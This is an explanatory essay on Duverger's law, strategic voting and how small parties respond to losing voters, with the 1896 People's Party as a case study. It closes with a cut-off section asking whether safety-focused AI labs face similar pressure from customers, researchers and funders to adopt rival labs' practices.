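# Duverger's law and the pressure on safety-focused AI labs to conform

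## How plurality and runoff elections draw voters away from small parties

Duverger's law is the generalisation that plurality rule tends to produce competition between two parties. Under plurality rule, each district fills one seat, and the candidate with the most votes wins it, even without a majority. The French political scientist Maurice Duverger formulated the law in 1946. Part of the explanation is that supporters of a small party often vote for a larger one they find acceptable, because they think their favourite cannot win.

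Something similar may happen among companies that build advanced AI. A frontier developer trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A safety-focused lab is a developer that gives reducing severe AI risks as a main reason for its existence, such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. A small lab with unusually strict policies still needs customers, staff and money, and the people who supply them may prefer a developer that looks likely to lead the field. If they do, the lab may come under pressure to adopt the leaders' practices. It is hard to judge whether that pressure exists, and whether it resembles the pressure on small parties, without knowing the electoral mechanism fairly exactly. The mechanism is narrower than its popular summary, and political scientists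 still argue about how often it operates.

### Lost seats and wasted votes

*Factors in a Two-Party and Multiparty System* (Duverger, 1972) illustrates the law with a district of 100,000 moderate voters and 80,000 communists. If the moderates split between two parties and each gets more than 20,000 votes, neither can reach 80,000, and the communist candidate wins the seat with 44 per cent of the vote. Duverger expected the moderate parties to unite before the next election, or the weaker one to gradually disappear.

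A second moderate party with 15,000 votes would not change the result, because the larger one would still win with 85,000. The pressure on a small party's supporters therefore depends on both the party's size and how close the main contest is.

Duverger traced the weaker party's decline to two causes. One is the mechanical effect, the under-representation of small parties when votes turn into seats. In 1964 the British Liberals received 11.2 per cent of the votes but 1.4 per cent of the seats. The losing party is under-represented even when there are only two parties. Duverger cited an English rule of thumb, the law of the cube, which says that the ratio of the two parties' seats equals the cube of the ratio of their votes. A party that leads by 55 to 45 in votes would then lead by about 65 to 35 in seats.

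Long-run averages of the effective number of parties, a count that weights each party by its size, show the same shrinkage from votes to seats. In a table on the politics blog Outside the Beltway, the British average for 1945–2019 is 2.95 by votes and 2.21 by seats. Canada's average falls from 3.28 to 2.51, and India's since 1991 falls from 6.27 to 4.77. The way votes are converted into seats produces this drop even if nobody behaves strategically.

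The psychological effect occurs when voters and parties foresee the mechanical effect and turn to contenders that can win. Duverger held that voters know that a vote for a third party rarely yields a seat and that a split between similar parties helps their common opponent. He called the result "polarization", meaning only that votes gather on the two strongest parties.

Parties can also react by merging, declining to stand, or changing their positions. Fey (2007), in *Duverger's Law Without Strategic Voting*, showed that such decisions can be enough to produce a two-party result. In Fey's model, every voter votes for the candidate she likes best, and the candidates care about policy. If the last-place candidate withdraws, her votes go to rivals with similar positions, so she may get policy closer to what she wants by leaving the race. Because the field can shrink to two without any strategic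 voting, a two-party result alone is weak evidence that voters behaved strategically.

Duverger's claim was weaker than the word "law" suggests. He described the electoral system as one force among several, which holds back new parties and speeds the decline of weak ones. His British example was the Liberal Party, which all but dropped out of contention between 1920 and 1935. He attributed the survival of the Belgian Liberals to the proportional representation that Belgium used from 1900. Under that system, a party can split without losing many seats. A conservative party with 6 million votes and 300 seats could break into three equal parts, and each would get about a hundred seats. Duverger was also unsure that plurality rule would reduce an established multiparty system, such as the French or the Italian, to two parties.

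### The compromising incentive

A voter has a compromising incentive when supporting a less-liked candidate over her favourite could stop a worse one from winning. To measure this incentive, let candidate 1 be a small favourite, candidate 2 an acceptable alternative and candidate 3 the worst outcome, and let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be the value she places on each one winning. Her vote changes the result only if two candidates are tied or nearly tied for first. Let p₁₂ be the chance that a single vote decides between candidates 1 and 2, and let p₁₃ and p₂₃ be the corresponding chances for the other two pairs.

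Now compare each choice with staying at home. A vote for candidate 1 brings an expected gain of

p₁₂(u₁ − u₂) + p₁₃(u₁ − u₃),

because it may lift her favourite past either rival. A vote for candidate 2 brings

p₂₃(u₂ − u₃) − p₁₂(u₁ − u₂),

where the subtraction covers the unlucky case in which she helps 2 to beat her own favourite. She should switch to 2 when the gain from voting for 2 is the larger, which rearranges to

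p₂₃(u₂ − u₃) > 2p₁₂(u₁ − u₂) + p₁₃(u₁ − u₃).

The factor of 2 appears because a voter who switches from candidate 1 to candidate 2 takes a vote from one and gives it to the other, which changes the margin between them by two. *A Mathematical Proof of Duverger's Law* (Palfrey, 1989) uses the same rule with utilities of 1, v and 0, but includes the 2 in its definition of the probability instead of writing it separately.

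Suppose a voter's utilities for candidates 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 6 and 0. The chance that one vote decides between 2 and 3 is 0.001, and the chance for each of the other two pairs is 0.00001. The left side is then 0.001 × 6 = 0.006, and the right side is 2 × 0.00001 × 4 + 0.00001 × 10 = 0.00018. The expected gain from switching to candidate 2 is about 33 times the expected loss.

If all three contests were equally likely to be decided by one vote, the same voter should stay with her favourite, since the right side would be three times the left. With these utilities, she switches once the contest between 2 and 3 is more than three times as likely to be decided by one vote as either contest involving her favourite. With the probabilities from the worked example, she should still switch if u₂ is lower, as long as it stays above about 0.3 on a scale where the favourite is worth 10. When a favourite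 has very little chance of winning, the alternative need only be slightly better than the worst candidate to justify switching.

The voter in this example likes candidate 1 as much as before. This distinguishes desertion, in which supporters leave their favourite because they think that candidate cannot win, from ordinary unpopularity. Vote totals look the same in both cases, so showing desertion requires evidence about voters' preferences or a comparison in which only the chances of winning differ.

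The calculation has a weakness as a description of real people, because it assumes that voters care only about who wins this election. The net gain from switching in the example is less than 0.006 on a ten-point scale, and in a large district the chance that one vote decides the result is usually far below one in a thousand. Someone who takes even slight satisfaction in voting for her favourite, or who hopes to build up the party for next time, may reasonably ignore such a small incentive.

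### How voters learn who can win

The probabilities in the formula come from voters' beliefs about how everyone else will vote. Palfrey assumed that voters know how preferences are distributed across the electorate and that each tries to affect the result. In equilibrium, the third candidate's share of the vote then falls towards zero as the electorate grows. By the law of large numbers, the vote shares in a big electorate are almost certain in advance, and any tie for first place will nearly always be between the two leaders. A vote is therefore far more likely to decide between those two than to change the result in any other way, so voters who prefer the third candidate abandon that candidate unless they are close to indifferent between the leaders.

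Palfrey's model has at least three equilibria of this kind, one for each pair of candidates, so it does not determine which two survive. If everyone expects the votes to go only to a particular pair, a vote for the third candidate is useless, people vote for whichever of the pair they prefer, and the expectation comes true. *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Myerson and Weber, 1993) includes this circularity in its definition of a voting equilibrium, in which voters act on their preferences and their perceptions of who is in contention, and the result justifies those perceptions. Viability, the shared expectation that a candidate has a real chance of winning, is therefore partly a belief about other people's beliefs. A candidate with wide support can lose nearly all of it if enough people believe that others will not vote for her.

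Voters seem to base their expectations about who can win partly on past rankings. *The Runner-Up Effect* (Anagol and Fujiwara, 2016) compares candidates who narrowly came second with candidates who narrowly came third in Brazilian, Indian and Canadian elections. Although both groups had lost with almost the same support, the runners-up were substantially more likely to stand in later elections and to win them. Finishing third instead of fourth made no such difference. This pattern is what one would expect if voters use the ranking to decide which challenger to support.

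The political scientist Gary Cox extended the argument to districts with more than one seat in his 1997 book *Making Votes Count*. Suppose a district has M seats, each person has one vote, and the M candidates with the most votes win. A vote can then change the result only by deciding whether the last winner or the strongest loser takes the final seat. Supporters of weaker candidates have the same reason to switch as supporters of a third candidate in a single-seat race. At most M + 1 candidates can therefore expect to keep substantial support, which means two when there is one seat. There may be fewer serious candidates in a district where one party is overwhelmingly popular.

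Cox also identified a case where three candidates keep their support in a single-seat race. If two challengers are almost exactly level behind a leader, their supporters cannot tell which one is more likely to tie with the leader, so neither group has a clear reason to switch. This balance looks fragile, since a credible poll that put one challenger ahead would start to draw voters away from the other.

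Real three-way races often fit neither pattern. *On the Theory of Strategic Voting* (Myatt, 2004) uses the example of the 1970 Senate election in New York. The conservative James Buckley won with 39 per cent of the vote, while two liberals, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, took 37 and 24 per cent. Many people thought Buckley won because the liberal vote was split. In Palfrey's equilibrium, one of the liberals would have lost nearly all of his votes, and in Cox's three-candidate equilibrium the two would have tied. Goodell actually finished 13 points behind Ottinger but still received more than 1.4 million votes.

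Myatt's explanation drops the assumption that everyone knows the state of the race. Each voter in the model has private and imperfect information, from conversations or a half-remembered poll. Under these conditions, expecting others to vote strategically can make a voter less willing to do so herself. A Goodell supporter might expect other liberals to switch readily on small hints. A slight true lead for either liberal would then be enough to unite the opposition to Buckley behind that candidate. The two cases in which her vote could matter, a tie between Buckley and Ottinger and a tie between Buckley and Goodell, become about equally likely, so she has little reason to leave Goodell. The more readily she expects others to switch, the more she has to fear that they are uniting behind the candidate she would be leaving. The stable outcome is partial desertion, in which the weaker challenger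 loses some votes but keeps many, and some voters with misleading information switch to the weaker challenger. Myatt (2007) contrasted this with earlier models, in which the weaker challenger loses all its votes.

I would not be needed for the difference to be plain: total collapse requires that supporters share a reliable picture of who is ahead.

### Runoff elections

Duverger expected two-ballot elections, unlike single-ballot ones, to favour many parties inclined to form coalitions. In his example, 100,000 conservatives divide 60,000 to 40,000 between two parties and face 80,000 communists. The communist leads on the first ballot. Before the second, the weaker conservative withdraws, that candidate's supporters move to the stronger one, and the conservatives normally win. Since the split does not normally lose them the election, conservative voters can support their favourite on the first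 ballot.

Voters still have a reason to abandon their favourite in runoffs that admit only the top two candidates. Suppose W has 40 first preferences, F has 35 and C has 25. W and F go through, and F loses the runoff by 45 to 55 because most of C's supporters prefer W. C would have beaten W by 60 to 40, because all of F's supporters prefer C to W. By voting for F, they therefore get the result they like least. Only six of them need to switch to C in the first round for C to take second place, by 31 to 29, and then beat W.

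The example holds with the same numbers if voters rank the candidates on one ballot and the count eliminates the last-place candidate first. If voters rank sincerely, C goes out first, and F then loses to W.

F suffers here despite being a strong candidate, with more than a third of the first preferences and second place. F can reach the runoff but cannot win it, and blocks somebody who could. Supporters of a candidate with 2 or 3 per cent have less reason to compromise. Their first-round votes usually do not affect which two candidates go through, and they can choose between the finalists later. They need to worry only when the race for second place is very tight. Plurality rule gives them no later choice, so it puts more pressure on them to compromise. The incentive in a runoff also depends on a harder forecast. F's supporters must predict the results of two possible second rounds, and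 if they are wrong about F's weakness, they will have abandoned a favourite who could have won.

Fujiwara (2011), in *A Regression Discontinuity Test of Strategic Voting and Duverger's Law*, compared plurality and runoff elections for mayor in Brazil. The constitution requires a runoff in municipalities with more than 200,000 voters if nobody wins a majority in the first round. Smaller municipalities use a single plurality ballot. Municipalities just below and just above the threshold should be similar in most other respects, and a branch of the judiciary, not the mayors, keeps the voter register, so a jump in voting behaviour at the threshold is probably due to the rule. Fujiwara found that the single ballot led voters to desert third-placed candidates for the top two. Differences in the number of candidates, their parties or their observable characteristics could not explain this shift.

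*Eleições em dois turnos, competição política e gasto público* (Leal, 2017) reported the size of Fujiwara's effect. Candidates in third place or lower received about 15 per cent of the vote under the single ballot and 23 per cent under the runoff rule. If the runoff figure roughly measures sincere support, these candidates lost about a third of their potential voters under plurality. The true loss may be larger, since some voters in runoff towns also vote for someone other than their favourite. Leal added the 2012 elections and estimated a smaller difference of 5 percentage points.

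Fujiwara also found a stronger effect in close elections. This is slightly at odds with Myatt's model, in which voters have less incentive to vote strategically in more marginal contests, after accounting for how far behind their favourite is. The results are not fully comparable, though, because Fujiwara compares electoral rules and Myatt compares races under one rule.

Laboratory evidence gives Duverger less support. *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory* (Morton, 2019) compared plurality and runoff rules in elections where a majority had two candidates to choose from. Participants concentrated their votes to a similar degree under both rules, even where sincere voting was an equilibrium only under the runoff rule. Some people seem to gather behind a likely winner even without the incentive the theory describes.

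Some voters in French elections behave differently. The top two candidates in the first round qualify automatically for the second, and a third qualifies only with the votes of more than 12.5 per cent of registered citizens. *Expressive Voting and Its Cost* (2018) compared races on either side of that threshold and found that a third candidate's presence substantially raised the share of registered citizens who voted for any candidate. This suggests that some people vote when they have a candidate they like and otherwise decline to choose between the leading two, so the incentive to compromise has little effect on them.

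### How often voters desert

The Brazilian comparison measures the effect of a rule on vote shares, not how many individuals vote strategically. That number depends on whether we count all strategic voters or only those who desert their favourite. A strategic voter considers the odds, but if her favourite is one of the two leaders, she still votes for that candidate. Only strategic voters with a weak favourite have to vote for someone else.

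In *Inferring Strategic Voting*, Kawai and Watanabe (2013) used a statistical model of Japanese general elections to estimate that between 63.4 and 84.9 per cent of voters were strategic. Only 1.4 to 4.2 per cent of those strategic voters voted for a candidate other than the one they liked best. Even at the top of both ranges, that is less than 4 per cent of all voters. The estimates are ranges because the same preferences can support several equilibria, so the data cannot be used to identify a single figure.

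Earlier research mostly estimated how many voters actually deserted their favourite and called that strategic voting, which is why its figures look much lower than Kawai and Watanabe's first number. A large majority of voters would leave a hopeless favourite if they had one, but few are in that position on a given polling day. Part of the reason may be that parties with no prospects have already merged or stayed out of the race, in which case much of the voting rule's effect occurs before anyone votes.

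Evidence from many countries shows that plurality rule tends to produce two-party competition but does not always do so. In *Was Duverger Correct?*, Singer (2012) studied 6,745 single-seat contests in 53 democracies. Under plurality rule, the two largest parties generally received more than 90 per cent of the vote. Third parties did not disappear, but parties in fourth place or lower had very little support. Two-ballot contests had many more candidates, as Duverger had predicted. Ethnic divisions also affected the number of parties, even under plurality rule.

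*Duverger and the territory* (Bochsler 2019) covers fewer countries over a longer period, with results from about 72,600 districts in 216 national elections in nine democracies since the 1830s. About 48 per cent of the districts had two-party competition, 30 per cent were dominated by a single party, and about 23 per cent had several serious competitors. How well these results support Duverger's law depends on how one treats the dominated districts. They are not two-party contests, but they hardly count against the theory, since voters cannot stop a certain winner by abandoning their preferred candidate. Another complication is that 31 per cent of the districts had only one or two candidates. Where at least three stood, the third-placed candidate averaged 15.4 per cent of the vote, far above the zero in Palfrey's limit.

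The United States fits the law best, but it is a difficult case to learn from. A post on the LSE blog pointed out other features of the country that might produce two parties, including a presidential system and loose limits on campaign spending.

### Canada, India and the United Kingdom

Singer found that the top two parties took at least 90 per cent of the vote in 72 per cent of districts in plurality elections outside Canada, India and the United Kingdom, but in 18 per cent of districts in those three countries. These exceptions need an explanation because they include some of the largest democracies that use plurality rule.

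Regional parties are the traditional exception. Duverger's reasoning applies to a district, and different districts can have different pairs of leading parties. Palfrey described Canada as a patchwork in which each province tended towards two parties, but not the same two everywhere. A regional party with concentrated support is viable in the districts where it runs, so its voters there have no reason to leave it.

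Bochsler found that this explains less than political scientists had supposed. In 49 of the 87 elections with more than two main parties nationally, most districts did have two-party competition or one dominant party. But most of those 49 elections took place in Britain between 1886 and 1935 or in the nineteenth-century United States. In 35 of the 57 such elections since 1946, several parties competed within districts, where voters should have deserted the weak candidates until only two parties remained.

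In Canada much of this seems to happen because national politics affects local races. A large national party fields candidates in a regional party's stronghold even when they cannot win, because it wants to look national and every vote adds to its countrywide total. Some of its supporters there vote for it with the choice of prime minister in mind, which may be strategic even if it doesn't help decide the local seat. In the 1957 election the top two parties took an average of 91 per cent of the vote in districts where the two big national parties led, and 75 per cent in districts where a regional or local party was among the front-runners.

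India has a similar pattern of regional and national competition today, but it was previously an exception to Duverger's law for a different reason. For decades, small parties survived alongside a dominant Congress Party. The political scientist William Riker attributed their survival to Congress's position in the centre of the political spectrum. If Congress could beat every rival in a two-way contest, voters on either side of it gained nothing by uniting behind one challenger, so they might as well vote for the party they liked.

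In the United Kingdom, voters often can't easily tell which party is the main challenger. Bochsler identified four British elections in which close races for second place were widespread, the condition for Cox's three-candidate equilibrium. Myatt found that in 270 of 529 English constituencies in 1997, the Conservatives won between a third and a half of the votes cast for the three main parties, so their opponents could beat them only by uniting behind either Labour or the Liberal Democrats. Many opponents did so, and Myatt's calibration suggests that the Conservatives lost nearly 50 seats because of strategic voting, although both opposition parties kept substantial support.

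In Singer's figures, the third-placed party had more votes than the margin between the top two in 1.4 per cent of American districts, 30 per cent of Canadian ones, 36 per cent of British ones and 43 per cent of Indian ones. These are upper limits on the share of seats that the party's remaining voters could have changed by switching to one of the top two, because some of them preferred the winner anyway or saw no difference between the leading two.

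## What small parties do when they lose voters

Duverger's law is a claim about where votes go, and a party can lose most of its supporters to a larger rival without changing its views. A safety-focused lab, by contrast, might face pressure to change its practices. Whether losing voters leads a party to make a similar change depends on what other options its leaders have.

### The options on a line

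Suppose voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 100, and each votes for the nearest party. A small party stands at 4, a large moderate party at 40 and the moderates' main opponent at 70. The boundary between two neighbouring parties lies halfway between them, so the small party gets 22 per cent of the vote, the moderates 33 and the opponent 45. The opponent wins, although 55 per cent of voters are closer to the moderates than to the opponent.

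The small party can persist in its position and leave the result to its voters. If more than 12 of its 22 points go to the moderates, the moderates win.

It can also withdraw, in which case the moderates win by 55 to 45. Fey's candidates left the race for this reason. But Osborne (1995) pointed out in *Spatial Models of Political Competition Under Plurality Rule* that candidates at the extremes who have some chance of winning may prefer to stay in if holding office is valuable enough in itself.

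If the small party merges with the moderates, the merged party beats the opponent only if its position is above 30. The small party therefore has to move more than 26 points, while the moderates move less than 10.

Suppose instead that the small party moves to 24 on its own. Its vote rises from 22 to 32 per cent, but all ten points come from the moderates, so the opponent still wins with 45 and the party's moderation has no effect on who governs.

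Finally, the moderates may adopt the small party's policies. If they move to 20 on the line, they take ten points from the small party, which falls to 12 per cent, and lose ten in the centre to the opponent, which rises to 55. They still have 33. When voters are spread evenly, a party between two others gets half the distance between them wherever it stands, so adoption looks pointless. Large parties do it anyway, so they must have reasons that are not represented on the line.

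A small party gives up part of its position only if it moves toward a larger party or merges with one. The parties also become more alike when the larger party adopts the small party's policies, but in that case the larger party has changed. Similar programmes are therefore poor evidence that the small party gave up anything, unless we know where each party stood before.

### Why two parties converge

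The best-known argument that electoral competition changes parties' positions comes from the economist Anthony Downs, whose *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) developed a 1929 model by Harold Hotelling. If the same line has only two parties, at 20 and 60, the boundary between them is at 40 and the party at 60 wins by 60 to 40. If the party at 20 moves to 50, the boundary moves to 55 and that party wins by 55 to 45. Its rival can then force a tie by moving to 50 as well. Neither party can now gain by moving away. A party that moved to 45, for example, would lose by 47.5 to 52.5.

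The two parties meet at the position of the median voter, who has equally many voters on either side. Osborne's proof holds even if voters are unevenly spread. A losing party can always tie by copying its rival, so neither will stay in a losing position. And if they are tied anywhere else, either can win outright by moving to the median.

Strong convictions do not necessarily keep parties from converging. Osborne showed that two parties that care only about policy, with ideals on opposite sides of the median, converge if they know where the median voter is. A party that insists on its ideal loses and gets its rival's policy. If the parties are unsure where the median voter is, they stay apart, because each can accept a somewhat lower chance of winning in return for a policy it likes better.

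The argument also assumes that everyone votes, so a party can move to the centre without losing its committed supporters. When voting takes effort, some of them will stay at home if the parties look too similar. The rival loses some supporters for the same reason, so abstention weakens the incentive to move to the centre but doesn't always remove it.

A third party disturbs the result more seriously. If two parties stand at 50 and a newcomer enters at 52, the newcomer takes 49 per cent and the other two share the remaining 51. Established parties that expect this may keep their distance from each other. Palfrey (1984), in *Spatial Equilibrium with Entry*, modelled two established parties that choose their positions knowing that a third will then enter wherever it can win the most votes. With evenly spread voters, they settle at 25 and 75. The newcomer enters at 50 and gets 25 per cent, while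 the others get 37.5 per cent each. If the party at 25 moved to 35, the newcomer could enter at 34 and leave it with 20.5 per cent.

In Palfrey's model, the third party loses, but its presence keeps the large parties' positions apart. This works only if the third party is willing to run and lose. Osborne found that the separation disappears if parties care only about winning and would rather stay out than lose. Palfrey also assumes that people vote for the party they like best, even if it will lose, so the third party's supporters don't desert it.

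Downs's argument concerns two parties that can each expect to win by moving to the centre. A small party that would still finish third there has much less to gain from the move.

### When moderation costs votes

*Are Niche Parties Fundamentally Different from Mainstream Parties?* (Adams, Clark, Ezrow and Glasgow, 2006) tested whether moderation benefits real parties. The study covered eight Western European democracies from 1976 to 1998, using election manifestos to estimate parties' positions and surveys to estimate voters' positions. It counted communist, green and extreme nationalist parties as niche parties. Mainstream parties tended to move with public opinion, while niche parties did not. Niche parties lost votes when they moderated, but mainstream parties had no similar loss.

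A plausible explanation is that people who vote for a niche party are far from the centre. When the party moderates, it moves away from them and towards voters who already have a larger party they like. Niche parties also tend to depend on activists, who care more about policy than about holding office.

Ezrow (2008), in *On the inverse relationship between votes and proximity for niche parties*, found a matching pattern in twelve Western European countries between 1984 and 1998. Niche parties far from the centre of the electorate had more support than moderate niche parties, while radical positions reduced support for mainstream parties. The study compares different parties, so it is weaker evidence about what happens when one party changes its position.

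A party can also dilute its identity by campaigning on more subjects, even if it doesn't moderate any policy. *Ethno Regional Parties Cannot Be Everything to Everyone* studied parties that represent a regional or ethnic minority, using more than 40 years of election results from eight democracies. When these parties broadened their agendas, they tended to lose votes at the next election.

The German Greens are hard to fit into any general rule. They were a radical environmentalist party in the 1980s and later took up feminism, multiculturalism and other left-libertarian causes. Grant and Tilley (2018), in *Fertile soil*, cite research suggesting that this broader appeal helped them to grow. The effect of taking up new issues may depend on whether those issues appeal to a party's existing supporters.

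Cause and effect are also hard to separate in these studies. Meyer and Wagner (2013) argued in *Mainstream or Niche?* that parties are more likely to switch between a niche and a mainstream profile after disappointing results, especially if they are small, young or in opposition. If so, some parties that moderate are already in decline, and part of their later loss may have happened anyway. I would give the finding of Adams and his colleagues considerable weight as evidence that moderation is risky, but less as an estimate of how many votes a party loses by moderating.

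These results are also hard to apply to plurality elections, because most Western European countries use proportional representation, which gives voters little reason to leave a small party. Where voters do desert small parties, a party might lose them whether or not it moderates.

### How large parties respond

In *Competition Between Unequals*, Meguid (2005) studied how larger parties compete with niche parties, using data on green and radical right parties in 17 Western European countries from 1970 to 2000. She defines a niche party as one that campaigns on a few new issues outside the usual economic divisions. A large party can ignore such an issue, oppose the niche party's policy, or adopt it.

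These tactics change not only the distance between parties but also how much attention voters pay to an issue and which party they trust to deal with it. When large parties ignore an issue, it seems less important. When they oppose the niche party, they draw attention to the issue and make the niche party's position more distinctive. When they adopt its position, they also draw attention to the issue, but they offer its supporters a similar policy from a party with a better chance of governing. Adoption therefore strengthens the compromising incentive, because the large party becomes a more acceptable second choice and fewer supporters need to be persuaded to switch.

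Meguid measured the tactics mainly from manifestos. She found that opposition from both the main centre-left and the main centre-right party was associated with a rise of six percentage points in the niche party's vote, while dismissal and adoption were associated with substantial falls. A large party can therefore help a niche party by attacking it, and may choose to do so when the niche party takes votes mostly from a rival. Meguid's 2008 book describes large parties using niche parties as weapons against their rivals.

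Grant and Tilley retested Meguid's argument on green parties, using 347 elections in 32 countries between 1970 and 2015. They treated a large party as dismissive if less than 5 per cent of its manifesto dealt with green issues, or if its favourable and unfavourable statements roughly balanced. Otherwise they classed it as adopting or opposing environmental policies, depending on which kind of statement was more common. At first they found no clear effect of the large parties' tactics. When they looked at changes in green support within countries, they found that green parties did about 1.2 points better if both large parties adopted environmental policies than if both opposed them, the reverse of what Meguid predicted.

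The age of the green party seems to explain much of the disagreement. Most of the elections in Meguid's data took place when green parties were new. In Grant and Tilley's estimates, adoption by a large party lowers a green party's vote by about 0.9 points at its first election, makes almost no difference at its third and raises it by about 1.3 points at its sixth. Once voters associate the environment with the Greens, a large party that talks about it reminds them why the Greens exist. Survival may explain some of this pattern, since a party that reaches its sixth election probably has unusually loyal supporters.

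Contrary to what Duverger's law would suggest, Grant and Tilley found in the same study that the electoral system had little effect on the green share of the vote after accounting for wealth, unemployment, nuclear power and regional government. Regional government mattered more, perhaps because winning local office lets a small party show that it can govern. Many green voters may care more about expressing support than about affecting the result, although with an average green vote of 2.4 per cent, a modest amount of desertion would be hard to detect.

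Large parties can move away from a newcomer rather than towards it. *What are the Effects of Entry of New Extremist Parties* presents a model of proportional elections in which a single extremist party enters on one side and both the centre-left and the centre-right move away from it. The model assumes that most voters are near the centre and that the established parties care about policy.

### The People's Party in 1896

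The People's Party, or Populists, grew out of farmers' organisations in the American South and West. Its 1892 platform called for a graduated income tax, public ownership of the railways and telegraphs, post office savings banks, and the unlimited coinage of silver. Farmers in debt wanted silver coinage because it would increase the money supply and raise prices. The party's presidential candidate that year, James Weaver, won 8.5 per cent of the vote and 22 electoral votes, and the Populist vote grew in the congressional elections of 1894.

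In July 1896 the Democrats rejected the gold standard, which their own president, Grover Cleveland, supported. They adopted silver and nominated William Jennings Bryan. When the Populists met two weeks later, they knew that running their own candidate would split the silver vote and help the Republican, William McKinley, but that if they endorsed Bryan, they might disappear into the Democratic Party. Endorsing him was especially bitter for many southern Populists, who had been fighting the Democrats at home.

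The delegates tried to do both. They nominated Bryan for president but refused his Democratic running mate, Arthur Sewall, a banker and shipbuilder from Maine, and chose Thomas Watson of Georgia instead. In many states the two parties divided a shared list of presidential electors between them. The Populists kept their name, their organisation and most of their platform, including public ownership of the railways. They gave up an independent presidential candidate and, in practice, control of what the campaign was about. In their platform, they called the money question the pressing issue of the election. Henry Demarest Lloyd, a journalist who supported the party, compared silver to the cowbird, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests.

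Bryan lost the electoral vote 271 to 176, and Watson received 27 electoral votes for vice-president. In 1900 one wing of the party backed Bryan again, while the other ran Wharton Barker, who got about 50,000 votes, compared with about a million for Weaver in 1892. Legislatures in many states banned candidates from appearing on the ballot under more than one party's name, which made it much harder for parties to share a candidate again.

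Some Populist policies became law after the party declined, but others never did. Congress committed the country to gold in 1900, defeating free silver, the demand for which the Populists had sacrificed most. It created postal savings banks in 1910, and constitutional amendments ratified in 1913 allowed a federal income tax and established the direct election of senators. The railways never came under permanent public ownership. Many reformers outside the party worked for the measures that succeeded, so the Populists do not deserve all the credit.

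The Populists only partly fit the usual account of small parties losing voters. They endorsed Bryan while they were still growing, because they expected to lose voters after a large party had adopted their most popular demand. Their supporters then had little reason to come back. The Populists changed few of their stated policies, but the alliance greatly reduced their ability to campaign for them.

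### Predictions for a small organisation

A small organisation with a distinctive position does not necessarily change it after losing support. It is more likely to do so if it has a realistic chance of becoming one of two leading contenders, if moderating would win more supporters than it would lose, and if its present supporters have no other organisation to support. Poor results should make its leaders more willing to moderate, especially while the organisation is small and young.

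Moderation may still leave the organisation worse off. If people support it because it differs from the leaders, each step towards the leaders removes part of their reason for choosing it, and people who want the leaders' approach can already get it from the leaders. The most committed supporters would then probably leave first, by abstaining or backing a stricter newcomer. It would be much better evidence of a Duverger-like pressure if support instead rose after a concession and the new supporters said the old position had made the organisation look unable to win.

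When a larger rival adopts an organisation's issue, the organisation is likely to suffer most if it is new and few people yet associate the issue with it. An established organisation may gain from the extra attention. An alliance is likely to preserve the demands both partners share and put the others at risk, even if they remain in the smaller partner's published programme.

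## What an AI counterpart would require, and how race models differ

AI developers do not stand for election, so a counterpart to Duverger's law needs another group in the role of voters. A safety-focused lab must depend on that group's support, and the group's members must have a reason to support a rival even though they think the lab's policies are better. A search found no published work that applies Duverger's law to AI developers. The nearest link is an online essay, *5 general voting pathologies*, which treats lesser-evil voting as a problem that a different voting method could fix. The comparison is therefore a hypothesis that combines separate literatures on elections and technology races.

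The main rival explanation for why labs conform also comes from research on races. In a race model, developers trade safety for speed to reach a prize first. A lab may drop a strict policy because its competitors have none, even if every customer, employee and investor would have stayed with it.

### When supporters would have a reason to leave

A district has only one seat, but most of the rewards in AI can be divided. A lab with a tenth of the market collects roughly a tenth of the revenue, and its customers get what they paid for, so the market looks more like proportional representation. There would be a single prize if the first developer to reach some level of capability could stop the others from catching up, but this would affect supporters' choices only if they believed it. In an intermediate case with lasting room for three leading developers, Cox's argument about multi-seat districts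 would suggest that four could keep substantial support.

An AI counterpart would also require supporters to choose between labs, as a voter with one vote must choose between parties. But a company can pay for several developers' models at once, which economists call multihoming, and an investor can own shares in rivals. Supporters who can back both a large lab and a small one don't need to desert the small one.

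Large-scale desertion also requires a shared view of who can win. Benchmark results, revenue and company valuations help create one, but developers often have unreleased models that are stronger than their public ones. In Myatt's model, the weaker challenger kept many of its supporters when information was imperfect in this way, so partial desertion seems more likely than collapse among AI labs.

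Even then, supporters gain little by switching if the leading contenders are much alike. Suppose the voter from the earlier example, who valued the three candidates at 10, 6 and 0, instead valued them at 10, 6 and 5.9, with the same probabilities. Her expected gain from switching would be 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, and her expected loss would be 2 × 0.00001 × 4 + 0.00001 × 4.1 = 0.000121, so she would do better to stay with her favourite. Similarly, a researcher who thinks the two biggest developers are equally careless has no reason to leave a careful small lab to help one of them beat the other.

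Finally, supporters have to care about who eventually wins, not only about what they get now. A company that moves to a rival because the rival's model writes better code prefers the rival's product. A harder case is a company that likes the small lab's product but leaves because it expects the lab to fail and doesn't want to depend on it. This is still desertion, but the company is protecting itself rather than trying to stop a worse developer, so it has no compromising incentive.

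Unlike voters, a lab's supporters also differ in how much their support counts. One large investor or government may be enough to make a lab viable. If a lab has a few large supporters who can talk to each other, they are less likely than millions of voters to withdraw their support just because they expect others to.

### Customers, governments, researchers and funders

Customers give a lab revenue and data. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes how users' prompts and corrections can improve a model, which then attracts more users. Switching also gets harder as AI systems learn a customer's habits and become part of its work. Early support can therefore help a lab to lead later, so beliefs about which labs are viable may partly come true. In other respects customers are a poor match for voters, because they can use several suppliers and mostly buy for the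 product itself.

Governments award contracts and grant legal permission. They may care a great deal about which developer leads, but they can usually buy from more than one. They can also threaten a developer directly. A lab that gives in to a threat from one powerful buyer is bargaining, and this can happen even when everybody expects the lab to win.

Researchers fit the role of voter better. They usually work for one developer at a time, and some choose it with the long-run outcome in mind. Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, wrote that dozens of people work on capabilities there because they think it is good for Anthropic to be at the frontier, but wouldn't do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. This is one critic's estimate, but the reasoning he describes resembles a strategic voter's. Any of them who would rather nobody did this work have already compromised, and would have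 a reason to move if Anthropic stopped looking like a contender.

Funders often provide capital before a lab has much revenue. An investor who wants a return will avoid a lab that looks likely to fail, whatever its safety policy. A donor who wants AI to go well might also avoid it, because money for a lab with no influence may change nothing. Both can support several labs, though a limited budget forces some choice.

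### How two labs can cut safety without losing anyone

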